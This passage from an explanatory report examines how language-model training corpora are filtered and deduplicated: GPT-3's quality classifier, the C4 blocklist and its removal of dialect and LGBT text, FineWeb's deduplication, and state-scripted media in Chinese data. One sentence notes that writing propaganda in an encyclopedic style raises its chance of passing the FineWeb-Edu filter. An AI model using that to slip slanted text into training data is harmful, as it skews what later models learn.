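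The sellers in these deals are mostly large publishers with distinctive content and lawyers to negotiate for them, both of which a hobby site lacks. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a machine-readable system of consent and payment, cites Cloudflare as saying that small sites must either allow AI training or become harder to find. Collective schemes might help, but a scheme that has only just found its first customer cannot yet have paid many people.

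*Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026) lists a report that the Belgian publisher Mediahuis secretly agreed a €40 million deal with Google. At that price, a non-profit such as the Allen Institute could license text from at most a handful of publishers. Licensing thus returns some journalism to the richest companies' training data, which makes the public corpora that researchers can inspect a worse guide to what those companies use.

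### A corpus built only from permitted text

A developer could avoid all these disputes by using only text whose owner has given permission. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built an eight-terabyte corpus this way in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They accepted text in the public domain and text under licences that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They rejected licences that exclude commercial use, text generated by language models, and sources where somebody other than the owner might have attached the licence. They also searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a suitable Creative Commons notice, then manually reviewed the 1,000 largest domains and kept only those where the licence covered all their content.

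The resulting dataset has 30 sources, including scientific papers, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, books published before 1929, open-source code, wikis and technical discussion forums. American patents are the second-largest source. The writers are people whose employer or funder requires openness, programmers with a tradition of sharing, and authors who died long ago. Ordinary news and personal blogs are scarce because copyright applies by default, and most of their writers keep it without thinking about it.

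The selection affects what models learn. Kandpal and colleagues trained small models of identical design on different corpora, each for 28 billion tokens. The model trained on their filtered and reweighted text did best on two tests of scientific and academic knowledge, but did significantly worse than models trained on ordinary web text on three tests of everyday common sense. They suggest that their corpus lacks relevant material, and cite research linking one of the common-sense tests to personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports.

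None of the tests measured moral or political views, so it is not known whether training on patents and parliamentary debates changes them. The Common Pile does well as a general-purpose corpus, because two larger models trained on it perform about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar training budgets. But it is no more representative of what people write than the web is. It also does not fully settle the question of consent, since Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that someone who chose an open licence did not necessarily have AI training in mind.

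## Quality filters and word blocklists: from GPT-3 and C4 to the audits of 2025 and 2026

Developers discard most of the text that remains after opt-outs and paywalls. They mainly use quality filters, which are rules or trained classifiers for judging whether a page is good enough to keep, and blocklists, which remove every page that contains a listed word. For OpenAI's GPT-3, filtering and deduplication reduced 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3 per cent. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, justifies this on the grounds that raw Common Crawl is lower in quality than more curated collections. It cites Wikipedia as an example of high quality but never defines the term.

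### The GPT-3 filter

OpenAI started from text it already considered good: Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. It trained a classifier to distinguish this text from random Common Crawl pages by the words they contain. The classifier scores each new page by the estimated probability that it came from the favoured collections.

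OpenAI could have kept every page above some cut-off. Instead it made the decision partly random, so that some pages unlike the favoured text would get in. For each page, the software draws a number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones. It keeps the page if the number is larger than 1 minus the page's score. In the version of the distribution that OpenAI used, the probability of drawing a number above x is (1 + x)^−α, where α controls how strict the filter is. OpenAI set α to 9, so a page with score s survives with probability

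(2 − s)^−9

This comes to 0.3 per cent for a page that scores 0.1, 2.6 per cent for one that scores 0.5 and 42 per cent for one that scores 0.9.

The value of α strongly affects how many pages the filter keeps, and the reasons for choosing it can be practical. *The Pile* (2021) describes an open training dataset whose makers copied the method. They chose α = 3, which kept 24 per cent of their Common Crawl pages, because that gave them the amount of text they needed. With α = 9 they would have kept 6 per cent.

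*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ideal classifier of this kind would give a page the score f / (f + r), where f is how common such pages are in the favoured collections and r is how common they are in the raw crawl. A high score therefore does not mean that a page is accurate or well written. Suppose recipes make up 1 in 1,000 favoured pages and 9 in 1,000 raw ones, while election reports make up 9 in 1,000 favoured pages and 1 in 1,000 raw ones. Every recipe then scores 0.1 and every election report 0.9. The raw crawl has nine recipes for each election report, but the filtered text has about 15 election reports for each recipe.

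OpenAI then skewed the mix further by setting each source's share by hand. Filtered Common Crawl made up about 82 per cent of the available tokens but only 60 per cent of the training mix, while an expanded version of WebText made up 4 per cent of the tokens and 22 per cent of the mix. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered crawl.

### Whose school newspaper scores well

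Web pages usually contain little information about who wrote them, so it is hard to tell whose writing a filter removes. School newspapers are an exception because each comes from a known place. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high schools and linked each school to census data about its area. They rebuilt OpenAI's classifier from its published description and scored every article.

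Schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, as did larger schools. Each effect is small when the others are held constant. A doubling of local home values adds about one percentage point to a school's average score, and so does an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree. The combined effect can be larger. The study estimates that a public school in an entirely urban county, where 60 per cent of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000, would score about 11 points higher than a public school of equal size in an entirely rural county, where the figures are 20 per cent and $200,000.

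Under OpenAI's rule, an article that scores 0.20 has a 0.5 per cent chance of being kept, and one that scores 0.31 has a 0.9 per cent chance, so the urban school would get nearly twice as much of its writing into the data. But all the school and census variables together explain only 14 per cent of the differences between schools.

Subject matter had a much stronger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and writing in the first or second person lowered it by 5.

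Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with other ideas of quality:

- Articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as unreliable scored about the same as articles from reliable ones.
- In 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the examiners' marks were only weakly correlated with the filter's scores (0.12). The essay question mattered far more, and essays about whether advertisements exaggerate did best by a wide margin.
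- Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels. They even scored lower than fan fiction.

The result for news matters most here because it means that removing the misinformation opt-outs leave behind would require a different quality filter.

The schools all used the same website template, so they were not a random sample, and their newspapers are an unusual kind of text. The favoured collections are also unusual. In a public copy of WebText, 1 per cent of the domains supply 75 per cent of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian contribute the most. The Reddit users whose votes selected pages for the original WebText were mostly young men, and in 2016, 43 per cent of Reddit's users called themselves liberal and 19 per cent conservative.

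### Websites that describe their authors

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied the wider web using 10.3 million sites from Common Crawl that have an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves. The team extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations from these pages, then ran ten filters on one other page from each site. Six were quality filters, including a copy of GPT-3's, and four were programs that developers use to keep only English text.

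To compare filters that use different scales, the team looked at what each would do under a strict cutoff, which keeps only the top-scoring 10 per cent of pages, and a lenient one, which removes only the bottom 10 per cent. A filter whose scores were unrelated to occupation would keep or remove about 10 per cent of every occupation's pages. The GPT-3 copy would keep 38 per cent of news correspondents' pages under the strict cutoff. Under the lenient one, it would remove 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages and 24 per cent of estate agents'.

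These results depend on which text the classifier is trained to favour. A classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit would keep 43 per cent of game developers' pages, while one trained on Wikipedia especially favours the pages of sopranos and conductors. One trained on pages that Wikipedia cites favours quilters' pages least. Lucy and colleagues conclude that some of these quality classifiers act more like filters for subject matter.

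Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, even within the same topic. The team had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay for editors. Businesses' pages tend to be short and repetitive. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the relationship was small, and the team found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

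One program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as a page associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mix English with another language, and others are in English but contain many foreign names. Language detection reduces the amount of English text by people outside the main English-speaking countries, though developers may think of it as a technical step that involves no judgement.

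### C4's list of bad words

The C4 team used simpler rules. They took the April 2019 Common Crawl archive, dropped lines that did not end in punctuation, and removed pages with fewer than five sentences or a low probability of being English. They also removed every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally used to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. It includes "sex", "porn", and slurs, some of which are also used among the people they describe.

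A word that makes a bad autocomplete suggestion can be ordinary in a medical article. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist to examine what it had removed. They grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary, and only 31 per cent fell into mostly sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to occur in removed documents. In a sample of removed documents that they read by hand, 22 per cent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage.

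The list also removes long documents more often than short ones. It removed about 8 per cent of C4's documents but 21 per cent of its tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for those that stayed. This is expected because a single listed word is enough to remove a document. If a 400-word passage has a 2 per cent chance of containing a listed word, a document ten times as long has an 18 per cent chance.

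Dodge and colleagues then estimated the dialect of each document with a statistical model built from tweets and census data. The blocklist had removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. The blocklist can't be the main reason C4 contains so little African American English, although people often cite these figures to explain it. The model classed 0.07 per cent of the finished corpus as African American English, and restoring the removed documents would less than double that share.

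### African American Language in twelve corpora

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to twelve corpora, using the same dialect model. The paper uses the term African American Language for a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. For example, speakers may say "he be driving" to mean that he drives habitually, or leave out "is", as in "he at home". For most of these corpora, the table gives the share of documents that the model assigned to this variety.

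| Corpus | Documents labelled as African American Language (%) |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18 |
| Dolma | 0.12 |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12 |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11 |
| The Pile | 0.08 |
| C4 | 0.07 |
| FineWeb | 0.03 |
| OpenWebText | 0.03 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01 |
| RedPajama | 0.007 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009 |

RedPajama-v2 is a lightly filtered pool of text that developers are meant to select from, while FineWeb-Edu has one of the strictest filters. The top figure is rough, since it comes from a sample with a margin of 0.09 points either way, and the document counts printed beside it would give 0.39 per cent. Comparing FineWeb with its subset FineWeb-Edu is safer. The educational-value filter used to create the subset reduced the labelled share by a factor of about thirty.

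Three annotators who speak African American Language read 1,054 texts from C4 to check how much of the text labelled as that variety really was. They found features of it in 44.7 per cent of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those to which it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Of the texts in finished C4 that did have the features, the annotators thought 51 per cent were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to be by a human.

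So the true shares are probably lower than those in the table, unless the model also misses many genuine texts. The error rate also makes comparisons less certain, because a filter that removes lists of song titles would lower a corpus's figure without removing anything that a speaker of the variety wrote. The same problem affects the 42 per cent that Dodge and colleagues found, because they used the same model.

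Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters on texts from RedPajama-v2, half of which the model labelled as African American Language and half as White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave lower scores to the African American Language texts. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing.

Some of the gap may have nothing to do with dialect. The test used texts that the model had labelled with a probability of at least 0.8, but the annotators had found the features in fewer than a third of such texts in C4. The African American texts were also shorter, averaging 510 words or tokens against 785, and filters tend to favour long texts. In another test, most of the filters scored transcripts of African American speech higher than tweets or hip hop lyrics. The web contains few such transcripts, and the team suspects that the choice of sources affects representation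 more than filters do.

### The 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audits filters meant to remove harmful text. The researchers took about 100,000 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl archive, picked out sentences that mention people's gender or origin, and ran four filters on them: the C4 list, a list of slurs, and two trained classifiers for abusive language.

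The C4 list flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mention cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It also flagged 61.4 per cent of sentences that mention women and 47.3 per cent of those that mention men. None of the other three filters had a similar gap for transgender people. The slur list flagged sentences about them slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people, at 3.5 against 5.7 per cent, and the two classifiers flagged both groups at nearly the same rate.

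The first pair of numbers covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, not all sentences about each group, and this can create a gap by itself. Suppose the C4 list flags 50 of 1,000 sentences about each group. If the other filters flag 53 more sentences about cisgender people and 15 more about transgender people, the list's share of the flagged sentences is 50 out of 103 (49 per cent) for cisgender people and 50 out of 65 (77 per cent) for transgender people. These shares are close to the published figures, even though the list in this example treats the groups identically. The earlier findings on C4 make a real gap plausible, but the audit does not measure its size.

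The team found its sentences by matching names and words against reference lists, and this method may explain some of the results. The C4 list flagged 99.3 per cent of sentences that mention Central America, while the slur list flagged 0.2 per cent. A rate so close to 100 suggests that most of the sentences for that region came from a single repeated advertisement or a mismatched word.

In the audit's other main finding, human readers disagreed with the filters. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of those a filter had flagged. The team oversampled sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not an error rate for typical flagged text. The students agreed only moderately with each other. They also judged single sentences, whereas C4's makers removed whole documents, and a harmless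 sentence can come from a page almost nobody would want in a training corpus.

The students' reasons show that the decision to keep or remove a sentence depends heavily on what the reader thinks the corpus is for. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible. The sentences to keep included an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad. A company that wants a homework assistant would probably remove it, and the text alone isn't enough to determine which decision is right.

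### What developers gain

Developers filter because it improves their models' test scores. When Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on text filtered to different degrees, accuracy on school science questions generally rose with stricter filtering. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) cites gains for FineWeb-Edu over unfiltered data on three tests of academic and scientific knowledge, although it argues that educational value alone is not enough to select good text. Filtering also helps in Arabic. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), an Arabic version of the educational filter gave the best accuracy of the methods tested, even though another filter kept about a quarter more text.

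These gains have made such filters standard. FineWeb-Edu's makers had a large language model rate sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier on those ratings to score the whole corpus with less compute. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the English web text for Apertus, a recent open model, came from FineWeb-Edu and two other filtered collections. The developers also applied toxicity filters in nine languages, but exempted FineWeb-Edu because its educational filter was already so selective.

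Strict quality filtering leaves less text to train on. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) notes that FineWeb-Edu and a similar dataset achieved their gains by removing about 90 per cent of the data, which leaves too little for the longest training runs. Languages with less text run out sooner. In the experiments in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping only the top 10 per cent of the Arabic text meant repeating it ten times.

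Stricter filtering does not always help, either. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested a GPT-3-style filter at six levels of strictness. Very strict filtering made the models worse at some tasks, and a shortage of text could not be the cause because every training set was the same size.

Even when a filter helps, it may do so for reasons unrelated to any general idea of good writing. Nait Saada and colleagues found that, for several favoured collections, stricter filtering raised test scores but made the model worse at predicting the favoured text, sometimes worse than with no filter at all. This contradicts the common belief that these filters work by selecting text that resembles the favoured collections. The researchers explain that, under the scoring formula, a page does well partly by being unlike the ordinary web, so the classifier mostly removes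 junk and does little to find pages that resemble the favoured ones. The best test scores came from using the science test's own questions as the favoured text, in which case "quality" means little more than usefulness for the test.

The FineWeb-Edu filter also partly tests whether a page sounds like an encyclopedia. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 to 7 per cent of pages went from rejection to acceptance. Students who rated 100 of the most affected documents by the same written criteria gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the language model had. Someone who wanted to get propaganda into a corpus could therefore improve its chances by writing it in an encyclopedic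 style.

### Would leaving out the filter be neutral?

Much of raw Common Crawl consists of repeated privacy policies, computer code, pornography and spam. If developers stopped filtering it, they would no longer impose their idea of quality and the data would be closer to untouched, but a model trained to match its frequencies would learn to produce a lot of this material.

Dropping the filter would make the data more representative of the pages in the archive, but it would do less for the people whose writing is scarce. Without the blocklist, the share of C4 labelled as African American Language rises from 0.07 to 0.11 per cent, a gain of some 166,000 documents. The variety remains extremely rare because most of the shortage arises before the blocklist applies. Deas and colleagues' annotators also judged a larger share of the restored text inappropriate for a model to produce than of the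 text that had passed the blocklist, although they often disagreed about individual cases.

A filter can also undo distortions on the web, such as those caused by junk networks that generate pages without limit. It is hard to see why keeping all those pages would be neutral just because the developer did nothing. Gururangan and colleagues argue that some selection is unavoidable, because nobody can take a uniform random sample of everything people have written, and that the right selection depends on what the model is for.

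Some filters are still easier to defend than others. A rule that removes a legal document about same-sex marriage because it contains the word "sex" fails by its makers' own standard, which was to remove offensive language. Favoring election news over recipes is harder to assess, because it might suit one model and not another. These studies don't establish what either kind of filtering does to a model's moral or political views, because they measured which text survives, and the training experiments measured knowledge and reasoning.

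Dodge and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a web corpus should document what they excluded. They published C4 both with and without its blocklist, so others can look up the removed pages and argue about them. OpenAI has published neither GPT-3's classifier nor the pages it rejected. To learn whose writing the classifier removed, researchers have had to build their own copies of it.

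## FineWeb: how removing duplicates changes what counts

A page that passes every filter may still appear in the data dozens of times. Common Crawl fetches many of the same pages month after month, newspapers print the same agency reports, and some sites are copies of other sites. Developers therefore have to decide how many copies of each text to keep. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran some of the best-documented experiments on this while building FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes these experiments.

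### How developers find copies

One reason to remove copies is that a model trained on the same passage hundreds of times tends to memorise it word for word and may repeat it later. Copies also use up computing time that could go to new text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, add that the damage from heavy repetition may persist even if the developer later trains the model on more text.

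*K2-V2* (2025) describes an openly documented model whose developers started with 48.8 billion documents, nearly all from the web. Removing exact copies left 40.2 billion, and removing near-copies as well left about 6.4 billion web documents.

Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, FineWeb and many other corpora use a method called MinHash, which works in three steps:

1. The software breaks each document into all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs found in either.
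2. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The software keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every run in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number of all, so the two minimums agree with probability s.
3. The software repeats this with 112 hash functions and sorts the results into 14 groups of 8. It treats two documents as copies if all eight numbers agree in at least one group.

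All eight numbers in a group agree with probability s^8, so all 14 groups fail to match with probability (1 − s^8)^14. The chance of catching the pair is therefore

1 − (1 − s^8)^14

At a similarity of 0.75, s^8 is about 0.10 and the chance is 77 per cent. The chance is 92 per cent at 0.8 and only 5 per cent at 0.5.

Suppose a newspaper prints a 500-word agency report and changes 14 words in different places. Each change breaks five runs, so the similarity drops to about 0.75 and the software will probably still find the copy. If the newspaper changes 50 words, evenly spread, the similarity is about 0.33 and the chance of a match is 0.2 per cent. A text that a press office sends to hundreds of sites may therefore be counted once, or hundreds of times if the office lightly rewrites it for each site.

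The developer also has to choose which copy to keep. FineWeb keeps one at random, while Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled copy for Olmo 3.

### Within each crawl or across all of them

After basic filtering, FineWeb's 96 crawls contained about 36 trillion tokens. Hugging Face explains in a blog post that the team first assumed more deduplication is always better. It started with the newest crawl, worked back to 2013, and removed every page that matched one it had already kept. This removed up to 90 per cent of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens in total.

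The team then trained small models of the same design on 350 billion tokens each and compared their average scores on eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models trained on the strictly deduplicated text scored only slightly better than models trained on text with all its copies, and far below models trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus. When the team removed copies only within each crawl, which is the method FineWeb uses, 20 trillion tokens remained and the scores matched those of the RefinedWeb models.

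To find out what had gone wrong, the team looked at a crawl from late 2013, from which the strict method had kept about 31 billion tokens. A model trained on those tokens did worse than one trained on text the method had removed from the same crawl. The kept text contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

The pages that the strict method removed from the 2013 crawl had matches in later crawls, so the corpus still contained a copy of them, but the good pages lost the extra weight that their duplicates had given them. The pages left in the 2013 crawl were mostly ones that never appeared again, and many of those were junk.

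The table shows how many copies of three hypothetical texts each method would keep.

| Text | All copies kept | Copies removed within each crawl | Copies removed across crawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency report on 50 sites, all fetched in one crawl | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Page on one site, fetched in 20 crawls | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Junk page, fetched once | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The junk page is one text in 71 if the developer keeps everything, one in 22 under FineWeb's method, and one in three under the strict method. FineWeb's method also removes nearly all the weight the agency report gained from appearing on many sites, but none of the weight the second page gained from staying online. Removing copies only within each crawl therefore adds to the advantage of sites that Common Crawl fetches every time.

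Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing huge groups of copies, some with hundreds of thousands of pages, and that removing groups of fewer than about 100 copies does harm. They also tried milder ways of removing copies across crawls, such as keeping one page per web address, but all lowered the scores. *DataComp-LM* (2024), on another large web corpus, leaves open two explanations, that only large amounts of duplication do harm or that strict removal loses good documents.

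FineWeb's test is weaker evidence about the effect of repetition than it seems, because its models rarely saw the same page twice. Each model saw 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, so a page with 20 copies in the corpus would appear in the sample 0.35 times on average. The copies mainly made the page more likely to be picked. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) helps to separate the effect of picking copied documents from the effect of repeating them. A random sample from a corpus that still contained copies gave better models than a sample taken after strict removal, which suggests that copied documents tend to be better. But a sample that deliberately reproduced the original pattern of copies gave the worst models, so in that experiment it helped to favor copied documents when choosing texts, but not to repeat them as often as the corpus did.

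### FineWeb2 and the return of the copies

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) handle duplicates differently in *FineWeb2*, the same company's corpus of more than 1,000 other languages. They remove copies across all the crawls in a language, but record how many copies each surviving text had. They then repeat some of the texts, a step they call rehydration.

The team uses its quality filters to decide how often to repeat each text. It groups texts by how many copies each had and calculates the share of each group that the filters reject. Texts in the group with the lowest rejection rate appear ten times, texts in groups with a rate above the language's overall rate appear once, and the others get a weight in between. Suppose the filters reject 40 per cent of all texts but only 20 per cent of those with eight copies, the lowest rate for any group. Texts with eight copies then get a weight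 of 10, and texts in a group with a 30 per cent rejection rate get about 5.5.

In French and most of the other languages the team checked, the filters rejected an unusually large share of both the texts with no copies and the most copied texts. A text with a moderate number of copies can therefore count for more than one with thousands. Rehydration generally improved benchmark scores, but it also means the filters affect the data twice, first by removing texts and then through their rejection rates, which determine how often the remaining texts appear.

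*K2-V2* defends removing all copies first on the ground that repetition then becomes "a design choice, not an accident". The team chose to repeat the most copied texts most often. It used texts with two to five copies three times and those with more than 1,000 copies ten times, even though it found that groups of that size usually contain disclaimers or terms and conditions. Those largest groups have little practical effect because they make up less than 0.01 per cent of the training mix. The rule as a whole has a much larger effect, since texts with at least one copy supply about 65 per cent of the mix's ordinary English web text.

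Other developers make that choice differently. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, suggests giving a text more weight the more copies it has, but capping the weight for very large groups of duplicates, which it treats as a sign of spam or boilerplate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows Olmo 3 in using a quality classifier's score to decide how many times to repeat a text, so a text gains no weight from the number of sites that carried it.

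### State media in 136 countries

A dataset from October 2026 shows how much the method can matter. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for the websites of state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. This definition includes the BBC, which is editorially independent, as well as outlets that are not, such as Russia's RT. They found 118 million articles, 79 million of them in English.

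The researchers then made a second version that keeps only the latest copy from each web address. The English part fell from 79 million articles to 21 million, but the non-English part only from 39 million to 37 million. Copies across crawls had already been removed from FineWeb2, but not from FineWeb. When the researchers checked 3,000 articles with repeated addresses, 59 per cent were identical and the rest differed slightly in headers, footers or layout.

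English therefore makes up two thirds of the articles in the first version and little more than a third in the second. The same problem affects comparisons within a country. In the first version, Russian state outlets have 8.3 million pages in English and 6.2 million in other languages, so they appear to write mainly for foreigners. If their pages repeat at the average rates, the second version has about 2.2 million of their English pages and 5.9 million of their pages in other languages.

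FineWeb's method does not appear to favour state media over other English text. Keeping one copy per address removes about 73 per cent of the English state-media articles. Penedo and colleagues applied a similar rule to all of FineWeb's text and removed 71.5 per cent of the tokens. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts articles and the other tokens, but it suggests that state media's share of the English corpus would hardly change under such a rule.

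That share is small, between about 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of pages in each crawl, but its composition has changed a lot. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 per cent of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. (These figures apply each outlet's 2025 classification to every year; under the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent.) Li and colleagues attribute the jump since late 2024 to independent outlets blocking crawlers. Under FineWeb's method, such a block reduces an outlet's influence on the data more than it otherwise would, because its old articles stop gaining copies while articles from open outlets can gain another with each crawl.

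State media have a much larger share in some languages with little text online. They supply 17.8 per cent of FineWeb2's pages in Uyghur, 8.3 per cent in Turkmen and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian. Repeated crawling can't explain these figures, since FineWeb2 had already removed most of the copies. Applying the rehydration weights could raise or lower these shares, depending on how many copies the state outlets' articles had.

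### Should repetition add weight?

An article may appear on 200 sites because 200 editors each chose to print it, because one company owns all 200 newspapers, because a spammer set up the sites, or because a ministry placed it as part of a campaign. MinHash can't distinguish these cases because it compares only the words. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, cites a news article repeated across several online newspapers as an example of what its deduplication should remove.

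Removing duplicates makes the data represent distinct pieces of writing better and web pages less well, but a report that 200 editors chose to reprint then counts no more than a page nobody reprinted. Keeping every copy is also a choice about how much each text counts, because the weights then depend on spammers and the crawler's schedule.

Sometimes the answer has depended on how engineers divided up the work. Comparing every passage in a large corpus with every other is expensive, so some developers split the corpus into N parts and look for repeated passages only within each part. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which the software deletes a passage from any part that contains it more than once. If the copies are spread at random, a passage with C copies keeps, on average,

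C · (1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

copies. With 100 parts, a passage with 3 copies keeps 2.9 of them and one with 100 copies keeps 37. A passage with 1,000 copies keeps 0.04, so it will probably vanish altogether. Nobody has to decide that very common passages should disappear, and a different number of parts would give a different result.

Wang and colleagues propose turning this side effect into an explicit rule that developers can adjust. In samples of repeated passages, they found that the most frequent were mainly page templates, licence statements and advertisements, while the less frequent included quotations and reposted paragraphs. Their rule therefore deletes a larger share of the copies when a passage is frequent or long. Like the FineWeb teams, they judged the result by training models and comparing benchmark scores.

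FineWeb's eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. Several cover everyday life, such as what is likely to happen next or how to do a household task. Others cover school science or academic and professional subjects. The team chose them partly because even small models score above chance, with little variation between training runs. Text that helps a model with common sense and textbook knowledge raises its scores, which is a good reason to give lists of keywords less weight. But the tests don't measure whether a model has learned from a fair mix of countries, outlets or opinions, so two corpora that differ greatly in this respect could score the same. *FineWeb2* acknowledges that its tasks do not measure bias or diversity. The corpus includes its copy counts, so another developer could keep the same texts and use a different test to choose the weights.

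## State-scripted news in Chinese-language training text

Crawlers, filters and deduplication change the mix of text after people have written it. A government can act earlier, by telling newspapers what to print and punishing people who publish something else. Even if a developer took every page of the Chinese-language web in its original proportions, the Chinese state would still have influenced what the data contained.

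In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies of whether this kind of control affects language models' output. They concede that each study's results have other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six. Five of the studies are about China, though Li and colleagues found state media outlets from 136 countries in FineWeb and its multilingual successor.

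### Scripted passages in a web corpus

China's central government directs newspapers to print certain articles. The team started with 530,694 such articles, which earlier research had identified in party and commercial newspapers from 2012 to 2022. It added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. The paper calls both sets "state-coordinated media".

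The first study looked for these articles among the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. The software compared runs of five consecutive words. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the similarity of two documents is

(shared runs) / √(a · b)

where a and b are the numbers of runs in each. The team counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. An article with 400 runs and a web page with 900 therefore match if they share 120 runs, and a single copied passage of 124 words is enough for that. Two research assistants read pairs just above the cut-off and judged that 86 and 95 per cent of them, respectively, involved copying.

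About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3.3 and 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

The paper notes that 1.64 per cent is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because it counts state-coordinated text wherever someone has copied it, but counts Wikipedia only at its own web address. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, state-coordinated media matched about 12 times as many documents as Wikipedia did.

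Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company's, a machinery manufacturer's and one for reading novels. Most matching pages contain a scripted passage among other material, or official wording that has spread across the Chinese internet, rather than a whole reprinted article. CulturaX's makers had already removed duplicates, but methods that compare whole documents will usually miss a copied passage on an otherwise different page. A blocklist of official sites would also miss most of these pages.

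The count covers only what the state added. Censorship also removes text, and a corpus search can't find articles that nobody dared to publish. The study also can't show what commercial developers train on, since they may have removed the state-scripted text.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so the second study looked for traces of state-coordinated media in five of their models. The team selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated articles and the 1,000 most distinctive of other CulturaX documents. It gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if turning the continuation into the real ending meant changing fewer than 40 per cent of the characters.

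The models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The ordinary phrases are a demanding comparison because they include boilerplate, such as the Sina portal's notice that publishing an article does not mean endorsing it.

The team used a sample of CulturaX to check whether political slogans are easy to complete because they can only end one way. Of the ordinary openings, 44 per cent had only one ending, compared with 6 per cent of the state openings, so the state phrases were harder to guess.

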